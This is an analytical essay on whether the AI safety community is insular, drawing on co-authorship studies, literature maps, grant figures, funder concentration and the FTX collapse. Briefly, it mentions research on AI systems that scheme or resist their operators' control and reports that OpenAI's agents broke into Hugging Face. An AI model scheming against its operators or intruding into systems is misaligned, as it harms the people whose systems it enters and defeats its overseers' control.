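Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship links separating pairs of authors. Five or fewer links connect 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled. They conclude that the divide makes collaboration harder, though the figures for pairs within each group complicate this conclusion.

| Steps | Safety–safety pairs connected | Ethics–ethics pairs connected | Safety–ethics pairs connected |
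|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Ethics authors are less likely to be connected to one another within five steps than to safety authors. Compared with the same 21.5 per cent baseline, they would seem to be cut off from their own field. Mixed authors probably explain this. People who publish more have more co-authors and more chances to match a keyword from the other list. Mixed authors make up 18 per cent of everyone in the collection but 51 per cent of those with at least two papers. Shuffling assigns some safety and ethics labels to these well-connected people, which raises the baseline. Part of the gap between 16.9 and 21.5 per cent may therefore reflect how much people publish rather than which field they work in.

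By seven steps, the difference between safety–ethics pairs and the average pair within a group is only one percentage point and no longer statistically significant. But the result at three steps is a better measure of everyday contact, because seven steps is a long way for an objection to travel. At three steps, the safety–ethics figure is the lowest of the three, though all are small.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the fields. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. If the field labels were random, the figure would be 52.9 per cent, so only about 5 of the 58 points depend on who works on safety and who works on ethics. In networks with rewired ties, where each author keeps the same number of co-authors, the figure is 38.3 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore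 comes from some people having many co-authors and from ties forming clusters.

When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent, which suggests that these authors cross between the fields more than others do. This could help a group, because its most influential members hear outsiders' objections. But if the other members hear from outsiders mainly through them, the influential members can also filter those objections, as Dean Rusk did before the Bay of Pigs.

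The papers seem less divided than their authors. Roytburg and Miller built a second network linking papers that share an author. Homophily there was 71.2 per cent, and more than half of the links included in the calculation that involved a safety paper led to an ethics paper. They attribute this to a few bridging authors. About half the authors with two or more papers matched keywords from both lists, so some crossing looks fairly common, although a single stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed.

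### Who counts as a safety author

Distance from AI ethics is worth measuring, since ethicists are qualified to criticise some of the AI safety community's judgments. But the study does not measure distance from mainstream machine learning, because most of its papers came from mainstream conferences and many of the people it counts as safety authors are probably mainstream researchers.

The 9,634 authors in the collection who matched only safety keywords almost certainly include many ordinary machine learning researchers. They number about 16 times the 600 technical researchers that Stephen McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. He missed some people, and others had left the field by then, but neither could explain a gap that large. The homophily figure may therefore reflect how seldom ordinary machine learning researchers work with ethicists as much as it reflects the AI safety community.

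The sample includes so many outsiders because of its keywords. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", which engineers use in work unrelated to catastrophic risk. The ethics list includes "AI governance", although it is one of the AI safety community's main activities. If two members of a safety institute wrote a paper on interpretability and AI governance, both would count as mixed authors, as if they had crossed into AI ethics.

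The collection also leaves out preprints and forum posts. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they are not peer reviewed and because many later appear at conferences, so the same work could be counted twice. These are good reasons in a study of conferences, but the network therefore omits anyone who publishes only on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, the people with the least contact with conference reviewers.

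### Maps of the literature

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro found that safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, and that 97.1 per cent of them appeared at mainstream conferences. The 97.1 per cent figure is weak evidence that the field has joined the mainstream, because the sample included few other places where safety papers could appear. Seven of its ten venues were mainstream and the other three specialised in ethics. Silva and Oduro also defined safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller, whose definition includes robustness and explainability.

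The papers' subjects are more informative about insulation. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72 per cent of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 were mainly about scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk or control, which aims to keep an AI from doing harm even if it works against its operators. These subjects are central to several AI safety organisations, so the organisations probably publish much of this work in preprints, forum posts and company reports.

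The count of 28 may be too low because each paper received only one main subject, based on its title and abstract, so a paper about scheming could have been counted under red-teaming. Even so, the small number suggests that conference reviewers see little of the community's most distinctive work. This is more direct evidence about the community's insulation from mainstream machine learning than the distance between safety and ethics is.

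Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, defined the field much more broadly. In November 2023 they searched two scholarly databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, a category that covers AI systems that resist correction and arguments about superintelligence. They concluded that AI safety continues the tradition of safety engineering and argued against equating it with existential risk.

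This finding describes a literature rather than a community. A search for "robust" returns research on classifiers by people who may never have heard of effective altruism, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. But the finding does show that many qualified people outside the community work on related problems.

Kirchner and colleagues mapped writing on alignment in 2022, before most of the field's present members had joined. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), they found five clusters. One covered existing systems that act in an environment, and another covered existing systems that only classify or generate, such as language models at the time. The other three covered theoretical foundations, governance, and how to learn what people value. The field's members had therefore not all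 settled on one line of research, but a map of topics cannot show whether people within a cluster challenged one another.

Reading papers closely can reveal assumptions that a map of topics misses. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79 per cent never defined or described what values are, 82 per cent used people's preferences as a substitute for them, and 87 per cent treated alignment as maximising utility, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. Shazeda Ahmed had also led the earlier study of the community's epistemic culture.

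Smart and colleagues found these papers by following citations to four well-known works, at least three of which are about training AI systems on human feedback. That method usually works by maximising a score, so the sample was likely to contain a lot of utility maximisation, and they call the result unsurprising. The readers also agreed on whether a paper defined values only 75 per cent of the time, which is about a fifth of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. The results still suggest that researchers can share an assumption without defending it, which is one way homogeneity could do harm.

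AI research as a whole also has a narrow range of ideas. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of AI preprints with a topic model, a program that infers subjects from patterns of words. Variety had stopped growing in the preceding years, and research involving private companies was less varied but more influential than academic research. They point to causes unrelated to group loyalty. A method that suits the available computer chips attracts money, which pays for better tools and makes the method still more attractive. Researchers also have little personal reason to work on an unpopular alternative, even if the field would benefit. AI safety researchers use the same chips and methods as other AI researchers, so some of the similarity in their ideas may have the same causes.

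### Evidence from citations

Citation counts would be better evidence of whether safety researchers use outsiders' work, but few exist. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) cites Roytburg and Miller as evidence of "citation homophily", although that study measured co-authorship and deliberately avoided citations. The mistake matters because researchers can cite and respond to people they never co-author papers with.

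Jha and colleagues suggest that two clusters of researchers may keep apart because their aims conflict. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome a model that invents fewer facts, while someone worried about an AI takeover may object that the same improvement would help a deceptive AI. A network cannot show whether such a conflict explains a missing tie. Jha and colleagues also recommend that conferences set up separate pools of reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. Authors would then get more reviewers who understood their work but fewer who rejected its premises, which could give peer review some of the insulation of a forum.

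*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) uses a citation study to compare research on reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can improve them, with older research on metrics for judging generated text. To see which fields each literature draws on, the researchers assigned conferences and journals to a field, leaving out any whose scope was too broad.

They also found that 2025 papers on reward models cited work that was 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers on metrics. About 62 per cent of the citations in the reward model papers went to work less than two years old, against 47 per cent in the metrics papers. This fits the complaint by language researchers that newcomers overlook earlier methods, but the two concern different subjects, and many reward model researchers are not part of the AI safety community. Recent citations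 may also just mean that a field is moving fast.

### A direct test of insulation

A direct test would have to identify members of the community by something other than the words in their papers, such as staff pages, lists of fellowship alumni or grant records. It would cover conference papers, preprints and substantial forum posts, and count each piece of work once even if it appeared in several places. Researchers could then measure how much of the work members cite comes from non-members studying the same problems, and how often those non-members cite members.

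The result would need to be compared with that of another specialism. Suppose members of the AI safety community wrote 10 per cent of the relevant literature but direct 60 per cent of their citations to one another, six times the share expected by chance. Suppose also that researchers who study privacy in machine learning wrote 8 per cent of their literature and direct 50 per cent of their citations to one another, 6.25 times the share expected by chance. AI safety would have the higher percentage but would be slightly less insular by this measure. The comparison should also match authors by when they started and how much they have published, since newcomers have fewer ties whether or not a field is insular.

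Counting citations would still not show whether criticism has any effect. To find out, someone would have to read outsiders' objections to a member's work and check whether the member's later papers answer the objections, change the method or ignore them. With 200 objections from each specialism, a difference between response rates of 20 and 35 per cent would be too large to attribute to chance.

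Part of the sample should predate 2023. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) points out that language models may now generate citations with an unknown amount of human oversight. A recent paper may therefore cite an outside critic whom none of its authors has read.

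## Dependence on a few funders and employers in grant records

Whoever pays for research can influence it without writing or citing papers. In 2025, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving supplied most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Researchers at AI companies depend instead on their employer, which also decides what they may publish. In Janis's theory, a leader who favours one answer narrows the search for others. A dominant funder or employer could have the same effect even on people who never meet as a group, because they all need its approval.

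### Who pays

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, now commits far more than that by itself. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

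Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, put Coefficient's AI safety grants since January 2024 at more than $205 million. That is correct as a minimum but far too low as a total, even allowing for grants made after the article appeared. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. Transformer may have counted only one category of grant. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for applicants and donors, counted 226 public grants from two of Coefficient's funds in 2025 alone, worth about $400 million. This is probably higher than Coefficient's figure of $351 million for 2025 because the two define AI safety differently.

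The other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants to individuals and new projects. The table gives the bulletin's estimates in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
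| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| LTFF | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |

Many of these numbers are guesses. The bulletin gives only one figure each for LTFF and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the table repeats that figure for both years. Some money may also be counted twice, since one funder sometimes gives to another.

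The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is the least certain figure. The foundation is a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Zaremba explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the money will go to making AI models safe. In 2024 the foundation's grants included just $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

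### How concentrated the money is

Economists measure concentration by squaring each funder's share of the total and adding up the squares. The resulting index is 1 for a single funder, 0.5 for two equal funders and 0.1 for ten. Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025 had an index of 0.54, so it was slightly more concentrated than if two funders had split it equally. Coefficient's 72 per cent share accounts for 0.52 of the index, and the other funders account for the rest.

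On the 2026 estimates, Coefficient's share falls to 56 per cent and the index to 0.37, even though Coefficient more than doubles its spending. Much of the fall depends on the OpenAI Foundation. If only a quarter of its expected $250 million goes to AI safety proper, the index would be 0.44 instead of 0.37.

Governments and companies also pay for safety work, but they publish no comparable totals, so any index for the whole field rests on assumptions. One government programme, the British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, is a research fund of more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The next table counts governments as one payer and assumes that they spend $50 million a year and that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each spend the same amount on their safety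 teams.

| What the index includes | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy alone | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| With governments and $50 million per company | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| With governments and $100 million per company | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| With governments and $300 million per company | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Including the companies makes the field look much less dependent on any single source of money. But an independent institute can't apply for the money Anthropic spends on salaries, so the first row describes its position better than the others do. An Anthropic employee's salary comes from one source, so the index for that employee is 1.

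Even the first row may understate the problem, because it assumes that each funder judges grants independently. Coefficient advises more than 20 other donors on AI safety. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for Longview's pooled fund, offers donors a way to give without investigating organisations themselves. Donors who give this way all rely on the same judgments about which organisations to support.

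### Money from AI companies and their staff

The next large source of money is the AI companies' own success. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Anthropic had not decided how to govern the fund or whom to support when it announced the fund, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

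Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The founders' pledge covers every cause, including global health, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Still, one per cent of $112 billion would be twice what all the philanthropic funders in the table gave in 2025.

More donors would make the field less dependent on Coefficient but would not necessarily make the field's funding more secure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth already depends heavily on how AI companies perform. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and his stake was worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. If AI shares collapsed, several funders could have to cut their grants at the same time. The field suddenly lost a major funder when FTX failed.

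The new donors may also think alike. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that many organisations that monitor Anthropic employ people who share its staff's worldview. The EA Forum essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* asks what will happen if an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. An overseer could be lenient with the company to protect its own income, or because it sincerely shares the company's view of the risks. Only the shared view has much to do with groupthink, and rules about donations do little to prevent it.

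### How a funder could act as a partial leader

In laboratory experiments, directive leaders announced a preference and then ran the discussion. A funder doesn't run discussions among its applicants, but applicants read its opinions before they write their proposals. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited technical proposals, said that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process. Hiding this view would waste applicants' time. But a researcher who thinks the main danger lies elsewhere learns from the call that she would have to change the funder's mind as well as describe her project.

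Suppose Mei needs three weeks to write a proposal, and a grant would be worth 30 weeks of work to her. Applying makes sense if her chance of success is above 10 per cent. She reads what the funder has published, guesses that her chance is 5 per cent, and doesn't apply. If the true chance was 20 per cent, both she and the funder have lost something, and neither will find out. Grant records can't be used to measure how often this happens, because they don't include proposals that nobody wrote.

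In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient says that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see, such as policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave. This counts against the simple view that researchers do whatever the funder wants, since the funder has announced what it wants and too few capable people have come forward.

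Grantmakers therefore often start projects themselves. 80,000 Hours describes one who travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy run a fellowship. The institute had already considered the idea, but his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. In such cases, an applicant with a rival plan may be competing with the grantmaker's own.

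Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, says that these grantmakers mostly rely on personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), someone who recommended grants for SFF says he worked well beyond the required hours but could not seriously investigate every promising application. Overworked judges who consult one another and lack a fixed method come close to meeting two of Janis's conditions for groupthink, a lack of impartial leadership and a lack of methodical procedures.

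Coefficient has also made its procedure faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. With only two people deciding, there is less pressure to preserve group harmony, but also less chance that one of them will know why an idea is bad. Whether the change helps depends on how often the second person says no, a rate Coefficient could publish without naming any applicant.

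### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks claims that the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers drove the surge in mechanistic interpretability, though this is disputed. The claim is easier to believe about Anthropic than about the grantmakers. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* notes that Chris Olah, one of the company's co-founders, leads its interpretability research. A student who hopes for a job there has a reason to learn the method whether or not she expects it to make AI safe.

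The part about grantmakers has less support. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists what the funder regarded as its successes, including tests of AI models' hacking and biological skills, data on AI progress, tools for proving that code is correct, and Redwood Research's work on keeping control of AI systems that resist it. Interpretability appears only as one of the subjects taught at MATS. However, the list is not a full record of grants, and a funder could have encouraged the surge years earlier and then lost interest.

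Interpretability is also a common subject at mainstream conferences, where many authors receive no money from these grantmakers. Hendrycks directs a centre with its own research priorities, so he is not a neutral judge. Dated records of applications and grants would help to settle the dispute, but only the funders have the application records. The funders probably led the researchers if grants for interpretability rose before applications did, and probably followed them if applications rose first.

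### Critics, rejected applicants and rules

Coefficient does fund some criticism, including Transformer, which has criticised the field's insularity and questioned where Anthropic's money will go. Redwood, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, will receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years. But that investigation concerned OpenAI, not Coefficient, and Coefficient considers Redwood's approach among the most promising.

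Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient's grantmakers may instead have doubted that a campaign for a pause would work. Elmore could also apply to SFF, since Tallinn's stated priorities for it include speed limits on AI, off-switches and committees with a veto, but SFF gave less than a tenth as much as Coefficient in 2025.

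Coefficient provides clearer evidence that a funder's outlook can exclude good projects. It says that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, sometimes declines opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, such as funding conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy. Since the community has few conservatives, its members might not notice this gap.

Few rejected applicants have published accounts of their experience. In a comment under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one LTFF applicant complained of emailing twice in four months without a reply, and the fund apologised. That is evidence that the fund was overstretched, not that it punishes dissent. The shortage of complaints proves little either way, because applicants seldom learn the real reason for a rejection and may want to apply again.

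Regranting schemes let people get funding without going through the large funders, by giving many individuals a small budget each to grant as they choose. Manifund, which runs one in public, made 234 grants in 2025, slightly more than Coefficient. Its average grant was about $26,000, compared with $1.8 million at Coefficient. A newer platform, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and let anyone contribute reviews, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. Such grants can get unusual ideas started, but $50,000 would hardly pay one researcher in Berkeley for a year, so an idea that succeeds on this scale will still need a large funder's support.

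Conflict-of-interest rules vary by organisation. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI have not published a policy on donations from the companies' employees. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, which Tuna said would dispel any impression of a conflict. They can no longer profit personally from the shares, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still give them more to donate.

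### Working for an AI company

An employer has more direct power than a funder because it can stop a paper from being published. A funder usually sees a paper only once it is public, and if it dislikes the paper, it can refuse the next grant. An employer also controls access to the most capable models, which much of the research depends on.

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, but suspected that staying insulated would be harder now. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned research into products. Researchers who avoid projects they expect OpenAI's reviewers to block are in Mei's position.

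Publication review resembles Janis's mindguarding, except that it keeps unwelcome information from outsiders rather than from the group. Colleagues may still read the paper and argue about it, so the review insulates a safety team more than it silences it. Team members may have other reasons to hold back, including shares that they can't yet sell and that could lose value after a damaging result.

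Leaving an AI company is also expensive. A typical doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of what OpenAI pays its median technical employee. Philanthropy can help people leave. Coefficient's Project Tailwind looks for people who could start safety projects, especially staff at the leading AI companies. Catherine Brewer, one of its grantmakers, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major company to found an organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other offers, and she thought Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly. The researchers gained the freedom to publish but now had to persuade a funder.

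OpenAI says that its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project has no influence on how the British institute selects projects. Civil servants run the selection, so applicants have less reason to guess what OpenAI wants.

### The funders' replies

Coefficient has conceded much of the criticism. In 2025 it called itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It admitted it had been slow to see the growing value of technical safety work, and was glad the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making its own decisions in the meantime. It also says that many of its leading grantees want most of their money to come from elsewhere. It has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to help them do so, which suggests it is not trying to control them.

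Its staff also blame a shortage of grantmakers rather than narrow taste. Favaloro, who made technical grants at what was then Open Philanthropy, wrote that hiring had held his team back, and that a search for missed opportunities had turned up surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. The shortage of grantmakers explains why a good proposal may go unfunded without anyone objecting to its ideas, but it doesn't reduce the influence of the few grantmakers in place. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient job advertisement, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on the field within several years, but that most of the money is held up because there is only a tiny number of advisers.

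Defenders can add that the alternative to a few private funders may be worse. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, so the government leads safety work there. An American researcher whom Coefficient turns down can still apply to other, smaller funders.

More money won't widen the field if only a few organisations are ready to spend it. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that this is already true of AI safety policy in Washington, where a handful of advocacy groups use much the same tactics and have strong incentives to protect their positions. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that he did not expect the organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new donors arrive. Whether he is right depends on how those donors decide where their money goes. If Anthropic's employees added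 $500 million a year to the 2026 estimates and let Coefficient distribute all of it, the concentration index would rise from 0.37 to 0.47. If 50 of them instead gave $10 million each and chose the recipients independently, it would fall to 0.23.

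## The FTX collapse as a case

The AI safety community lost a large donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised nearly all his wealth to causes that effective altruists favour. He later went to prison for fraud. Some leaders of the movement had heard complaints about his honesty four years before the collapse, which makes the case look like one of the fiascos that Janis attributed to groupthink.

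### From Alameda to the Future Fund

As a student in 2013, Bankman-Fried met the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). MacAskill persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away. In 2017 Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run CEA. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried Years Before FTX*, published in March 2023, describes a firm staffed and funded by effective altruists. Jaan Tallinn, an early backer whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund now distributes, reportedly lent Alameda $110 million in cryptocurrency.

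In April 2018 four Alameda executives offered to buy Bankman-Fried out. He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 staff. He rebuilt the firm with close allies and founded FTX a year later.

The FTX Future Fund, FTX's charitable fund for the long-term future, opened at the end of February 2022. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher with long experience of grantmaking, ran it, and MacAskill advised it. According to its *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle have spent $1 billion.

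By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, as Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. Of these, 76 were for AI and came to $20 million, or 15 per cent of the money. The fund gave another $34 million to effective altruism in general, some of which probably brought people into AI safety.

At that pace, the fund would have spent about $60 million on AI in a year. By a narrow count, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety in 2023, so the Future Fund was probably one of the field's two largest donors for a few months.

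Much of the money reached researchers through "regrantors". The fund gave more than 100 of these people their own budgets and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. They made 60 of the 76 AI grants, from small awards to students to $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant from a language model. Regrantors also gave AI Impacts up to $250,000 to repeat its survey of machine learning researchers, and put $100,000 into a contest for criticism of effective altruism.

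### The collapse and the repayments

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with more than $8 billion of customers' money gone. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* quotes their letter, which raised "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that had paid for their grants. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the team expected many promised grants to go unpaid.

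MacAskill wrote in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) that the collapse threw dozens of projects into disarray because they could not use money that FTX had promised or already paid them. The money already paid was at risk because those who wind up a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed.

The best-documented repayment came from Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity that was the legal home of CEA, 80,000 Hours and several bodies that work on AI safety, including GovAI, BlueDot Impact and Longview. Robinson (2023), who ran its American arm, announced in *EV updates* that the British and American arms had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, which was all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

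A commenter under the announcement thought that almost all the other possible claims were far smaller, and that the estate would be less willing to pay lawyers up to $2,000 an hour to pursue them. A student with a $40,000 grant may therefore have had little to fear, but could hardly have known that in November 2022.

### What the leaders had heard

TIME based its account on documents and interviews with seven people, some of them anonymous. In the weeks before and months after the 2018 split, Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy. They said Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, had taken full ownership of a firm he had promised to share, and had sexual relationships with subordinates. In a document written for their confrontation with him, the executives accused him of "misreporting numbers" and predicted he would lie for his own gain.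 Nobody warned of a specific crime, and prosecutors date the start of the fraud to 2019.

According to TIME's sources, the leaders treated the complaints as an ordinary start-up quarrel. In one email TIME saw, a senior figure wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor". MacAskill remembers milder complaints. He says people told him Bankman-Fried was reckless, bad at managing conflict and inclined to double down. A reader asked him whether he had also heard about unethical conduct, and his published reflections leave this unclear.

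The leaders did take some action. MacAskill asked the investor most involved in the dispute whether Bankman-Fried should leave CEA's board, and the investor saw no need. A CEA employee later suggested that Bankman-Fried step down, partly because CEA now employed people who had left Alameda unhappy. He left in 2019, during what MacAskill describes as a general reform of the board. One of TIME's sources says that CEA also investigated its dealings with Alameda that year, and that MacAskill did part of the work.

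FTX's success then seemed to prove the critics wrong. The people who left Alameda had expected it to fail, but by late 2021 it and FTX were enormously profitable on paper. Some of the former critics traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund or took its grants. MacAskill quotes a note in which one of them wrote of having "conceded epistemic defeat".

This was an easy mistake to make. The critics had forecast that the firm would fail and claimed that Bankman-Fried hid things, and his success refuted only the forecast. Suppose a leader in 2018 thought Bankman-Fried was equally likely to be honest or to be concealing losses. Suppose too that an honest founder had a 20 per cent chance of building a hugely successful exchange and a dishonest one 15 per cent. The exchange's success should then have lowered the leader's estimate that Bankman-Fried concealed losses only slightly, from 50 per cent to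 43.

### Friendship and money

MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for years and in 2022 called himself "remarkably aligned with Sam". But Mac Aulay was also an insider, and MacAskill says he was in closer touch with the people who had left Alameda or cut their investment. One senior member told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of old disputes at CEA. The leaders had ties to both sides, so friendship alone doesn't explain whom they believed.

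Accounts differ on how MacAskill treated Mac Aulay. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and a close friend of hers, told TIME that he took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" her. MacAskill has said that he recalls a heated conversation about a different matter, and that the person concerned does not think he meant to intimidate her.

Money better explains the community's response to Bankman-Fried in 2022 than in 2018. Commenters on the settlement calculated that the 2022 payments made up about 90 per cent of what Effective Ventures had received from FTX and related sources, which puts earlier gifts at roughly $3 million. When the first warnings arrived, Bankman-Fried was a promising donor but not yet indispensable. By autumn 2022, according to TIME, the Future Fund had given about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill.

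Former critics of Bankman-Fried also had reasons to think well of him once he was rich. A commenter under MacAskill's reflections argued that these critics' willingness to work with FTX was no evidence that he had reformed, because working with FTX gave them access to money. An early Alameda employee who had kept quiet told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing discouraged complaints from anyone who hoped for a job in an effective altruist organisation, which is a motive of self-interest rather than concurrence-seeking.

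### Janis's conditions in this case

TIME and MacAskill mostly describe phone calls, emails and private conversations, so readers can't use their accounts to check whether a meeting of leaders showed the symptoms of groupthink that Janis listed. The structural conditions are easier to check.

The evidence is strongest for a lack of methodical procedures. Robinson (2024), in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, says that the charity had a policy for vetting donors before the collapse, but that he cannot tell how much effort went into using it. Effective Ventures had no chief executive, and its volunteer boards oversaw about a dozen projects. Beckstead and MacAskill sat on those boards while holding positions at Bankman-Fried's foundation, so two of the people best placed to question Bankman-Fried also worked with him. Readers of MacAskill's post disagreed about whose job it had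 been to assess Bankman-Fried.

Information got lost as a result. One commenter had worried throughout 2021 that FTX was spending recklessly and propping up the price of its own tokens. The commenter told someone all of this, but later found that the person had forgotten most of it. The commenter thought several people had held "pieces of the puzzle". Groups in laboratory experiments fail in much the same way when each member knows something the others don't.

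A lack of impartial leadership may have contributed. The same commenter doubted that these worries had reached MacAskill, partly because many people saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried. If so, his known opinion was enough to limit what people told him, without any attempt to silence them.

Insulation fits less well, because the warnings came from inside the movement and reached the people at the top. Homogeneity is more plausible. Robinson writes that Effective Ventures used to give more weight to familiarity with effective altruism and to fields like philosophy when choosing trustees, and now gives more to operational experience. MacAskill thinks it would have helped a great deal to know that FTX had no working board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. People with a background in finance might have asked about these gaps sooner.

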